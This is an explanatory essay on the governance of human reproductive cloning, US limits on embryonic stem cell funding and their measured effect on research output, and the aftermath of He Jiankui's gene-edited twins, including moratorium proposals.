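The same disagreement stopped a worldwide treaty. France and Germany raised the matter at the United Nations, and in December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a convention against reproductive cloning. Two rival proposals had emerged by autumn 2003, and the United Nations' history of the talks, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, lists their sponsors. Costa Rica's proposal, which called for a treaty against all human cloning, had forty-five sponsors, including the United States, Italy, Spain and Nigeria. Belgium's had fourteen, including Britain, China, Japan and Brazil, and would have required countries to ban reproductive cloning but let each one choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning.

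On 6 November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put the matter off for two years without voting on either proposal. Iran had proposed the delay on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference. Belgium's delegate supported it, calling delay unsatisfactory but better than a divisive vote, the United Nations press office reported at the time. India's delegate said all states agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, but not on how to ban it.

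Both sides wanted to prevent the birth of cloned humans, but they failed to agree on a treaty, apparently because each preferred no treaty to the other's first choice. Belgium's side wanted a narrow treaty that banned only births. It preferred no treaty to a total ban, which would have outlawed research its members wanted to permit. Many on Costa Rica's side, which wanted the total ban, seem to have preferred no treaty to a narrow one. In their view a cloned embryo was already a human life, and banning only births would have given international approval to making such embryos and destroying them. Nigeria's delegate also objected that poor countries would end up supplying the millions of embryos that researchers needed.

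The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, and Italy then proposed a declaration in place of a treaty. The text called on states to ban all human cloning insofar as it was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Russia, which wanted to leave room for research cloning, found this vague enough to support, but Britain found it too strict. The Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

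The speeches reported in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) show how little the declaration changed. Britain, China and Japan said they would continue to permit research cloning under their own rules. Norway and Canada banned both reproductive and research cloning at home but still voted against the declaration, Norway because it saw no merit in a non-binding text. Singapore's delegate complained that countries opposed to medical research had "hijacked" the common concern about cloning babies. The American delegate urged governments to pass national laws without delay, although the US Congress had been failing to pass one for seven years. Germany voted in favour but said that this was no day to celebrate.

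### The clones that nobody saw

While diplomats argued, several people said they were going ahead with human cloning. Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, claimed in April 2002 that three women were pregnant with clones, two in Russia and one in an Islamic country. Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist and former partner of Antinori, disputed this. According to the Miami Herald, Antinori promised later that year that a cloned boy would be born in January 2003. He never presented a child for testing.

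Clonaid claimed to be the first to clone a human being. The leader of the Raelians, a sect whose members believe that scientists from another planet created life on Earth, founded the company in 1997. On 27 December 2002 it announced that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before, outside the United States. It promised proof by 5 January and asked Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, to arrange it. Guillen planned a blind test, in which the laboratories would not know whose DNA was whose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Claim of Cloned Baby Appears to Be a Hoax* (2003), he gave up on 6 January because Clonaid would not let the testers near the family. The company had supplied no name, photograph or DNA, and had not shown that the baby existed.

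Clonaid said the parents were afraid of losing custody, because a Florida lawyer had asked a court to appoint a guardian for the child. Real parents of a clone might well have had that fear. Clonaid's claim of five pregnancies from ten women is harder to excuse, because that was a better rate than fertility clinics managed with ordinary embryos. At the time, one of the most experienced laboratories in the world had not got a cloned human embryo past eight cells. Clonaid soon announced a second baby and eventually thirteen, again without evidence.

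Zavos is the most believable of the three, partly because he reported failure. In January 2004 he announced that he had put a cloned embryo into a woman, and two weeks later that the pregnancy had failed. Connor (2009), in *Fertility expert*, reported Zavos's larger claim to have made fourteen cloned embryos and transferred eleven of them to four women, none of whom became pregnant. A documentary film-maker recorded the work and vouched for it. The Independent quoted leading fertility doctors who dismissed the claim because Zavos had published no data, but Scientific American's *Doctor attempts to clone people* reported that experts were fairly confident he could have made the embryos.

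If Zavos did transfer the eleven embryos, the failure is unsurprising. If each embryo independently had Dolly's one-in-29 chance of becoming a live birth, the chance that all eleven would fail was (28/29)¹¹, or about 68%. A skilled team would probably have had no live births either, so the episode is poor evidence about whether human cloning can work.

A secret clone remains possible. The child would look like any other child who closely resembled one parent, and a family that wanted privacy would have no reason to order a DNA test. The need to publish helped keep scientists to the recombinant DNA pause. It would also expose someone like Antinori, who wanted attention, but not a doctor and patient who both wanted secrecy.

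### What researchers did instead

Research cloning went on openly wherever the law allowed it, but it made little progress for years. In November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a company in Massachusetts, announced the first cloned human embryos. It had put new nuclei into nineteen eggs. Seven began to divide, and none got beyond six cells. A British team at Newcastle got a licence in August 2004 and announced a cloned embryo the following May, but a year later it had still not produced stem cells from it. At Harvard, the approvals alone took more than two and a half years and involved eight boards and committees.

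South Korea appeared to be the exception. In February 2004 Hwang Woo-suk's group at Seoul National University announced the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In May 2005 it announced eleven more stem cell lines, matched to patients with spinal injuries, diabetes or an immune deficiency. That November an American co-author accused Hwang of ethical misconduct over the eggs used in the research, some of which had come from junior scientists in the laboratory. The university then investigated the results, and by January 2006 it had found that none of the eleven lines was what Hwang had claimed and that the 2004 result had also been fabricated.

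For nearly two years, then, scientists and governments wrongly believed that a foreign rival had solved the problem. After Hwang's first announcement, Advanced Cell Technology suspended its own attempts because it lacked money, and the University of California, San Francisco, did so because its attempts had not succeeded. Both resumed in May 2006, once it was clear that nobody had solved the problem.

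In May 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University succeeded in obtaining stem cells from cloned human embryos. With the best eggs, the group needed as few as two to produce a stem cell line. It used no federal money, which could not be spent on cloning embryos for any purpose.

In January 2018, scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned macaques, the first primates cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Both came from the cells of a fetus. The team also produced two babies from the cells of adult monkeys, which is closer to copying a living person, but both soon died.

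| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Females who received them | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, from adult cells | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques, from fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Macaques, from adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2, both short-lived |
| Clonaid's claim (2002) | Not stated | 10 | 5 | No evidence of any |
| Zavos's claim (2009) | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

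In January 2024 the Shanghai researchers reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had traced many of the earlier losses to faulty placentas and found a way to avoid the problem. Still, only one animal survived from 113 cloned embryos, eleven of which they had transferred.

### Law, demand or difficulty?

Technical difficulty is the strongest explanation for the early years. Before 2013 most cloned human embryos stopped growing within days, so a doctor who ignored the law would probably still have failed. Zavos and Antinori were willing to try and had access to patients, but as far as anyone knows they produced no cloned baby. The lack of a cloned baby in those years therefore doesn't show that the bans worked.

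That explanation has weakened since Mitalipov's group removed the first obstacle in 2013 and the Shanghai team showed in 2018 that a primate clone could survive birth. If difficulty alone had held people back, one would expect more attempts after those dates, but the well-known announcements came earlier, between 1998 and 2009. Somebody could now make the embryos, but most of the pregnancies would probably fail and some babies might die soon after birth, as some of the cloned monkeys did. Few doctors would want to put patients through that, even where cloning is legal.

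Demand for human cloning has been low. Most people who cannot have children can use ordinary fertility treatment or donated eggs or sperm, and cloning would add only the ability to have a child who is a genetic copy of one person. Still, Zavos apparently found four women willing to try, and a determined buyer could probably afford the eggs. Advanced Cell Technology used forty-one eggs from seven women, about six each, in its cloning and related experiments, and paid each woman $3,000 to $5,000. At that rate, the 277 eggs used to produce Dolly would require about forty-seven donors and cost roughly $140,000 to $240,000. Secretly recruiting that many donors and a dozen or so surrogates would be harder than paying them.

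Demand for cloning may fall further if a better alternative becomes available. In September 2025 Mitalipov's group reported using skin-cell nuclei to make eggs that sperm could then fertilise, so that a child would have two genetic parents and would not be a copy of anyone. The method is meant for the same infertile people whom Zavos and Antinori said they wanted to help, but it is far from clinical use. Of the 82 eggs the group made, only about 9% developed for around six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

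Governments had even less reason to want clones. A cloned baby would take twenty years to grow up and would give its country no obvious military or commercial advantage. In terms of the earlier games, a state gained little by continuing alone, so each could stop without caring much what the others did. Research cloning was very different because governments saw possible medical benefits and refused to give it up.

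The effect of the laws is the hardest part to measure, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because no clone appeared in places without a ban either. Professional norms probably mattered more, because they applied to skilled people everywhere. The groups that became good at nuclear transfer in human cells or in monkeys all stopped short of a human pregnancy, and the people who announced pregnancies had no comparable record. When the Shanghai team presented its cloned monkeys, Mu-ming Poo, one of the scientists in charge, said that the technical barrier to cloning primates had been overcome but that the team had no intention of cloning people. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has also forbidden placing a cloned human embryo in a womb, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

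These norms also help keep the technique dangerous. Cloning in other species improved through repeated failure, and no respectable team will accept the miscarriages and deaths that this would involve in women. The danger could become less of a deterrent if work on monkeys made the procedure much safer. A panel of the US National Academies recommended a legal ban in 2002, mainly because of the danger to women and children, and wanted the ban reconsidered within five years if there was strong new evidence of safety. Nobody knows how many of the people who now refuse to clone a baby would still refuse if it were safe.

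## What does a country lose by restricting research that others continue?

Countries that outlawed cloning babies gave up very little, because hardly any doctors wanted to do it. By contrast, many scientists wanted to work with human embryonic stem cells, and several governments were eager to fund them, but the United States withheld federal money from much of this work from 2001 to 2009. Researchers have since studied the effect by counting papers and surveying scientists. By the best-known estimate, American output fell far behind for about three years and then largely recovered. The loss was greatest in making new cells, which the policy had singled out.

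### A rule about money

Scientists usually have to destroy an embryo to get embryonic stem cells, but the cells then keep dividing in the laboratory, and a single "line" of them can supply researchers around the world. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human lines in 1998 with money from the company Geron.

Thomson needed private money because of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress has attached to the health department's budget every year since fiscal year 1996. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) quotes the amendment, which bars the department from paying for the creation of embryos for research, or for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed, discarded" or put at more risk than the law allows for a fetus.

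The amendment did not settle whether the government could pay for work on cells that somebody else had taken from an embryo. In 1999 the department's chief lawyer decided that it could, because the cells were not themselves embryos. On that basis, the NIH issued guidelines in August 2000 that would have allowed funding for work on new cell lines if private money had paid to create them. The NIH planned to review the first applications in April 2001 but cancelled the meeting a few days beforehand while the new administration reconsidered the policy.

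On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), "the life and death decision has already been made" for the existing lines, whereas funding work on later ones might encourage people to destroy more embryos. Bush said that more than sixty lines would qualify, but five years later the NIH had approved only twenty-one. All of them had been grown on mouse cells, which complicated any use in patients.

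Both rules restricted only federal funding. Scientists funded by a company, a donor or a state government could still legally make new lines, except in the few states, such as Louisiana and South Dakota, that forbade it. Anyone who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work apart, often in a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because it took too much time and money from other things.

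President Barack Obama lifted the 2001 restriction in March 2009, but Dickey-Wicker remained. ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a summary by a Southern Baptist advocacy group, lists it in the House and Senate spending bills for fiscal year 2026.

### A fall and a recovery

The American share of the world's research was shrinking in many fields at the time, so a smaller share of stem-cell papers would not by itself show that Bush's policy did damage. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) therefore compares stem-cell research with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, because it was a similar field that Bush had not restricted. Both fields had their breakthroughs in 1998, and until 2001 both spread from the United States to other countries at about the same rate.

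Researchers took sixteen founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and fifty-one on RNA interference. For each year up to 2007, they separately counted the later American and foreign papers that cited them. Suppose, as an invented example, that Americans at first publish 100 papers for every 100 foreign ones in both fields. A few years later they publish 90 for every 100 in RNA interference but only 54 in stem cells. The method attributes the fall to 90 to the growth of science abroad, and only the gap between 90 and 54 to American stem cell policy, a shortfall of 40%.

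The real shortfall averaged 41% from 2002 to 2007. It fell from 59% in 2002–2003 to 29% in 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The timing suggests that Bush's August announcement was not the whole cause. The shortfall was already 51% in 2001, although most papers published that year must have reported work that began before the announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. That may be right, but they estimate that a project took six months to a year to reach print, and nobody knew who had won until December, so some of the early gap may have had nothing to do with policy.

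The estimate also compares American output with that of other countries, so it would show a decline if American output had stayed level while foreign laboratories sped up. In that case, the United States would have lost some of its lead without doing any less research. Some foreign laboratories did speed up because of the American policy. Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance gave them an opening.

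### Why the counts disagree

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) had warned of a gap earlier, in *An international gap in human ES cell research*. From 1,392 search results, they identified 132 papers that used or derived human ES cells and were published between November 1998 and the end of 2004. A clear gap between American and foreign output opened after 2002. Yet American institutions kept entering the field at about the same rate as others, and 21 of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004 were American. American papers also appeared in more influential journals on average.

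In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found no significant overall effect from the US restrictions. Americans contributed to 34% of the stem-cell papers in the study, the same share as in RNA interference.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Period | American performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen-Smith and McCormick | 132 papers using or deriving the cells | 1998–2004 | Behind foreign output after 2002 |
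| Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* | 1,112 papers citing Thomson's 1998 paper | 1998–2006 | 36% of papers, against 47% in RNA interference |
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing sixteen founding papers | To 2007 | 59% below the expected level in 2002–2003, 29% below in 2004–2007 |
| Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem* | 993 papers on the cells | 1998–2008 | Overall share rose; share of papers on making new lines fell |
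| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers on the cells | 1999–2010 | 34% of papers, the same as in RNA interference |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in dates and definitions. Vakili and colleagues count only 42 papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a bad start makes little difference to a total that runs to 2010. Papers that cite Thomson include a good deal of related research that never used the cells, and American output looks worse on that measure.

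Moon and Cho offer the most useful explanation. They argue that the policy hurt the derivation of new cell lines much more than other work. The American share of all papers on the cells rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 30% in 2002–2005. Over the same period, its share of papers on derivation fell from 25% to 14%, while the shares of Britain and China each rose by about 17 percentage points. The derivation figures rest on few papers, only 94 of the 993. Still, one would expect the fall to be in derivation, because federal money could not pay for it but could pay for studying how the older lines developed.

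### Private donors, California and foreign partners

Rich universities adapted best. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues estimated the average shortfall at about 33% for the top twenty-five American universities and 46% for other institutions, and the top group recovered almost completely after 2003. Much of the lasting loss therefore fell on scientists whose employers could not easily replace a federal grant.

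State governments offered larger sums but were slower to pay. In November 2004 Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, which authorised the state to sell $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research over ten years. That was about $300 million a year, when the federal government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. But lawsuits blocked the sale. The state's new stem-cell agency did not award its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006, and it needed a $150 million loan from the state before it could announce a much bigger round that August.

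California's money therefore cannot explain the start of the recovery in 2004, though it probably helped to sustain it. Vakili and colleagues found that from about 2007 publications rose steeply in the states that had funded the work early and fell in those that never did. California and Massachusetts together produced 42% of American papers, but both were already strong in biology and might have pulled ahead anyway.

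American scientists could also get around the policy by working with foreigners. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001, but Furman and colleagues found no effect on them after that. Vakili and colleagues report that American stem-cell scientists worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. Americans collaborated especially often on derivation, so some of this looks like offshoring, with the foreign partner doing the work that federal grants could not cover.

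Bush's policy kept federal money out of the new lines, so it largely met its stated aim at home, which was not to use taxpayers' money to encourage the destruction of embryos. People who hoped it would reduce the number of embryos destroyed worldwide had more reason to be disappointed. By the end of 2004, according to Owen-Smith and McCormick, researchers had published work on 44 newly derived lines that were not eligible for federal funding.

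### Did the scientists leave?

Americans worried most about the departure of Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. Pedersen blamed political uncertainty, but he had decided to go before Bush announced the stem-cell policy.

To find out whether others might follow, Levine surveyed 365 American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields the following January. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell group thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), quoting Levine's surveys, reports that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have had a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times as likely to have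 had one from abroad.

The surveys recorded job offers but did not count how many people left, and a fashionable new field would attract offers under any policy. The stem-cell group also included more people born abroad (35% of laboratory heads, against 20%), who may have had more contacts in other countries. The strongest sign that policy mattered is that stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were especially likely to expect to move, even after Levine adjusted for age, tenure and field. Many of them could have moved within the United States, since 34% of stem-cell scientists' offers were for jobs in California.

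Some foreign governments set out to attract the field. Britain and Singapore allowed scientists to derive new lines and paid for the research. Levine's 2008 comparison shows that Singapore's share of papers related to the cells was 8.8 times its share of all biomedical papers. Britain's share was also higher than its share of biomedical papers, though by a smaller multiple. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* confirms that scientists in the field tended to prefer countries with permissive rules. Among American scientists, however, China appealed mostly to those of Chinese origin.

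### The cost of not knowing

After Obama's decision, two researchers who worked on adult stem cells sued, and in August 2010 a federal judge halted the new funding, finding that it broke the Dickey-Wicker rule. An appeals court soon suspended the order, but scientists still did not know whether their grants would survive (O'Quinn, 2011, *Sherley v. Sebelius*).

Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists again that November. California Healthline's *Survey* reports that, of 370 respondents, 50 were delaying plans for embryonic stem-cell research, 34 were turning away from it and 44 said uncertainty was getting in their way. More of them reported a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty than from the brief halt, according to the Cell Press announcement *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011). The scientists who chose to respond may have been the most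 aggrieved, but the finding fits the fall in American output before Bush had announced anything, when scientists did not yet know what limits to plan for.

The uncertainty also affected less controversial work. Many laboratories studied both embryonic cells and iPS cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult tissue such as skin, so a cut to embryonic cell research would have damaged iPS research too. Stanford Medicine's *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS* (2011) describes researchers choosing cells based on which qualified for federal money.

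### Germany's stricter version

Germany also used a cut-off date, but put it into criminal law. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prevented scientists from deriving stem cell lines in the country. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 let them import lines, with official permission, if foreign laboratories had made them before 1 January 2002. As with Bush's date, the aim was to keep German demand from causing anyone to destroy an embryo. In 2008 parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007 to let in better lines. This weakened the principle, because foreign suppliers could now hope that the date would move again.

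The German rule applied to everyone, so private donors and state governments could not fund a project it prohibited. Vakili and colleagues report that Germany produced 4% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, about half its share of other stem-cell research (8%) and of RNA interference research (7%). The United States had no such gap over the same period.

Still, the whole German gap cannot be attributed to the law. On Levine's broader measure, which includes related research that German law allowed, Germany was not among the nine countries whose share differed significantly from the norm. German scientists also helped derive new lines through joint projects abroad. Moon and Cho found that, as a result, Germany's share of derivation papers was similar to that of Sweden, which had permissive rules.

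### What the papers cannot measure

The American figures are weak evidence of what a country would lose under a national ban, because the policy left private and state-funded work legal and even paid for research on older lines. They also may not apply to more expensive fields, since Furman and colleagues caution that donors were able to make up for the missing funding partly because the field was small. Publications also don't show whether patients waited longer for treatments or companies took their investment elsewhere.

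Counting papers also leaves out whatever a country gains by restricting research. An experiment that nobody does lowers the count by the same amount whether it would have produced a cure or caused an accident. The benefit Bush sought was moral, and people who do not think an early embryo has a right to life would put its value at zero. People who think it does have that right would want to know how many embryos the policy saved, which none of these studies estimated.

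## Did the birth of gene-edited children show that restraint on heritable editing had failed?

In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose DNA he had edited. For more than three years, scientific leaders had been urging researchers not to do this, and Chinese health rules already prohibited it. Restraint had failed at least once, but it did not collapse afterwards. As of December 2026 there is no confirmed case of anyone else starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. Restraint may be harder to maintain over the next few years, because editing methods have become more precise and several companies want to develop them for parents.

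### Patients, embryos and pregnancies

Most of this work depends on CRISPR-Cas9, which Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues introduced in 2012, or on newer tools derived from it. A guide molecule leads a protein to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the protein cuts. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to use the repair to make the change they want. Sometimes the protein cuts in the wrong place or the cell repairs the cut incorrectly.

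Doctors already use CRISPR on patients' body cells. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the FDA approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. A mistake can seriously harm the patient, but the patient's children are unlikely to inherit it. Regulators can therefore treat body-cell editing much like any other risky new medicine.

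Scientists also edit embryos in the laboratory to study early development or to test the method. These embryos never enter a womb, so most objections are the familiar ones about destroying embryos. Editing becomes heritable when somebody uses an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The child may then carry the change in every cell, including the eggs or sperm that could pass it to the next generation.

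An edited embryo can also be a mosaic, with the change in some cells but not others, a problem the field has faced from the start. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells doesn't prove the rest are healthy.

Few couples need heritable editing to avoid passing on a disease. Most can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing helps mainly when every embryo would inherit the condition. A 2019 analysis of nineteen disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that this would apply to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. A 2020 report by the American and British academies estimated that at most about 200 couples in India were certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disease. It suggested that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

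### How "not yet" became a list of conditions

The first calls for restraint came in March 2015, amid rumours that somebody had already edited human embryos. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* describes an appeal by Edward Lanphier, chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors. They wanted scientists to agree not to edit human embryos, even for research. One of their worries was that a public outcry would hold back the treatments their industry was developing for patients.

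A week later, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) took a milder position in *A Prudent Path Forward*. Their group, which included organisers of the Asilomar conference, had met in Napa, California, that January. They supported laboratory research but wanted to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make edited babies, even in countries with lax laws, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. Everyone at the meeting came from the United States, so the group had no special claim to speak for people in other countries.

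Liang, Xu and colleagues (2015) confirmed the rumours in April, when they reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos in *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*. The Chinese team used eggs that two sperm had fertilised, which clinics discard because they cannot develop normally, and targeted the gene involved in beta thalassaemia. Of the 54 embryos the team could analyse, CRISPR had cut the gene in 28, and only four of those had clearly copied the new DNA the team supplied. The edited embryos were mosaics, and CRISPR had also cut DNA in the wrong places. Liang and colleagues thought clinical use might be premature. According to a historical bibliography of medicine, *Nature* and *Science* had both rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds.

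The International Society for Stem Cell Research soon called for a moratorium on clinical use, and the NIH described altering the DNA of embryos as "a line that should not be crossed", according to *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*. In December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee concluded, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee did not explain how to recognise such a consensus, or whether one country could reach it alone.

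In February 2017 a committee of the US academies set out conditions under which a trial might be acceptable. Researchers would have to aim to prevent a serious disease and have no reasonable alternative. They could change a gene only to a version that was already common and not known to do harm, and they would have to follow the children and later generations for a long time. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the academies neither recommended going ahead at once nor asked for a moratorium.

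*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* quotes the German Ethics Council's description of the change as a shift from "impermissible as long as risks have not been determined" to permissible if they are. Both wordings could lead to the same decision about any given trial, but under the earlier one, anyone who wanted to proceed needed other people's agreement. A list of conditions is easier to read as something researchers can check for themselves, especially if no international body has the authority to check it.

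### The experiment in Shenzhen

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice University and Stanford. His team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and one couple later dropped out. The team planned to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. Some people are born without a working copy and are highly resistant to infection.

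The twins had little to gain from the experiment. Clinics can wash sperm so that a father with HIV does not infect his child, and people can avoid infection later in life by ordinary means. The data He Jiankui presented showed that neither twin had the natural protective variant. Each had new changes in the gene, which nobody had tested in a person, and one twin still had a normal copy.

The story broke on 25 November 2018, when MIT Technology Review reported on the trial's entry in a Chinese registry and He Jiankui released videos about the twins. Three days later he spoke at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. The organising committee called his claim "deeply disturbing" in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). It criticised the trial's weak medical reason, poor design, secrecy and failure to protect the people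 involved. Yet the committee also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, so the scandal did not stop the movement towards conditional approval, at least that week.

By some accounts, He Jiankui believed that the 2017 American report supported his experiment. If so, he badly misread it. There was a simple alternative to editing, and the experiment created new versions of the gene instead of the common, well-understood ones the report had specified. Still, the episode shows the danger of publishing conditions without putting anyone in charge of applying them.

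China also had its own rules. In 2003 its health ministry prohibited fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. Ethical principles for stem-cell research, issued the same year, forbade scientists to put research embryos into a womb. Neither document made violations a crime. In January 2019 provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval, and that other people had supplied blood samples in place of the volunteers because Chinese rules barred men with HIV from assisted reproduction.

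He Jiankui broke China's rules and hid this from the people meant to enforce them. His experiment therefore does not fit the usual objection to moratoria, that a rival carries on when one country stops. China's science academy had co-hosted the 2015 summit, its ministry had prohibited this use of edited embryos, and its government had no programme to produce gene-edited children.

### The people who knew

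He Jiankui told some other scientists about the experiment before it became public. The Associated Press reported that Michael Deem, his former doctoral adviser at Rice, was present when some of the volunteers gave consent. Deem's lawyers denied that he had done any human research on the project. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more. Matthew Porteus of Stanford, who later sat on the committee that condemned the experiment, said that he had heard about the plan early in 2018 and had argued strongly against it. Stanford investigated its researchers and cleared them of misconduct.

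Several of these people followed a professional norm by objecting in private, but none is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. Some may have believed that the hospital had approved the work or that their advice would be enough. It was also not obvious whom a foreign scientist should tell. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend an international way to report suspected illegal or unsafe editing until 2021, three years later.

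The need to publish had helped keep scientists to the recombinant DNA pause, but it was a weaker restraint on heritable editing. He Jiankui wanted credit and revealed his work, but only after the twins were born. Publication after a birth exposes such work at least nine months too late to prevent the pregnancy.

### Prison and new Chinese laws

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. By then a second pregnancy had produced a third child. In January 2026 He described all three children as "healthy, beautiful babies" (New York Times, 2026), but nobody has independently evaluated them.

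Prosecutors had to use a law against practising medicine without a licence because China had no offence of heritable editing. The government closed that gap in March 2021 with the amendment that criminalised implanting cloned or edited embryos. In July 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidance that allowed supervised laboratory research but ruled out any clinical research on heritable editing for the time being.

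Institutions may not enforce such rules. Qiu (2026) argues in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that regulation alone will not fix the conditions behind deaths in the country's gene-editing trials. Her subject is broader than embryo editing, but her warning applies here because He Jiankui evaded rules that already existed.

### A second scientist, in Moscow

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, was the first person to announce that he might follow He Jiankui. In June 2019 he told *Nature* that he wanted to disable the same gene, CCR5, in embryos from women with HIV whose drugs were not working. Rebrikov argued that these women were more likely to infect their children than the fathers in Shenzhen had been. He hoped to go ahead within months if he could get permission.

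Rebrikov soon turned to a form of inherited deafness. He had found couples in which both partners were deaf because of the same faulty gene, so all their children would be deaf too. This came closer to meeting the American academies' conditions, since these couples could not have a hearing child by choosing among their embryos. Many scientists still objected that deafness was not serious enough to justify the risk, and some deaf people would not call it a disease. One interested couple began to have doubts.

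That October the Russian health ministry said that clinical use of heritable editing was premature, citing the view of the WHO's committee. Rebrikov edited some eggs in the laboratory but said that he would not start a pregnancy without approval. There is no sign that he ever received it. Unlike He Jiankui, Rebrikov had asked first, which gave his government the chance to refuse. It is hard to say how much the prison sentence in China influenced this, since Russia had declined two months before the Chinese court ruled.

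### A moratorium made of promises

*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, appeared in March 2019, between the Hong Kong summit and Rebrikov's announcement. It proposed that each government publicly promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave perhaps two years' notice and consulted other countries. It would also have to justify the use publicly and establish that its own society broadly supported it. The promises would not restrict research on embryos or the treatment of patients.

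The plan let each country decide whether to allow heritable editing. According to MIT Technology Review, its supporters thought an outright ban would be too "rigid". Leaving the decision to each country also made the plan easier to join than the cloning treaty the United Nations had failed to agree on, since a government that wanted to allow heritable editing one day could still promise to wait and to give warning. In an assurance game, each side will stop if it expects the others to, and a public promise with a notice period gives every side a reason to expect that.

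Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, supported the proposal, but other leading scientists did not. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who doubted a moratorium would have stopped a secret experiment that already went against what nearly all scientists in the field had agreed. Doudna had backed the 2015 call for restraint but declined to sign this one. She told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that countries needed requirements with consequences for breaking them.

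The American and British academies focused on a commission to set standards for a first trial. The WHO's committee was also reluctant to support a moratorium. The Transmitter reports that the committee asked for an international registry of editing research, with journals refusing to publish unregistered studies and funders requiring registration. A registry would have revealed the work of honest researchers, and perhaps that of a dishonest one who was careless. He Jiankui registered his trial only that November, after the twins were born.

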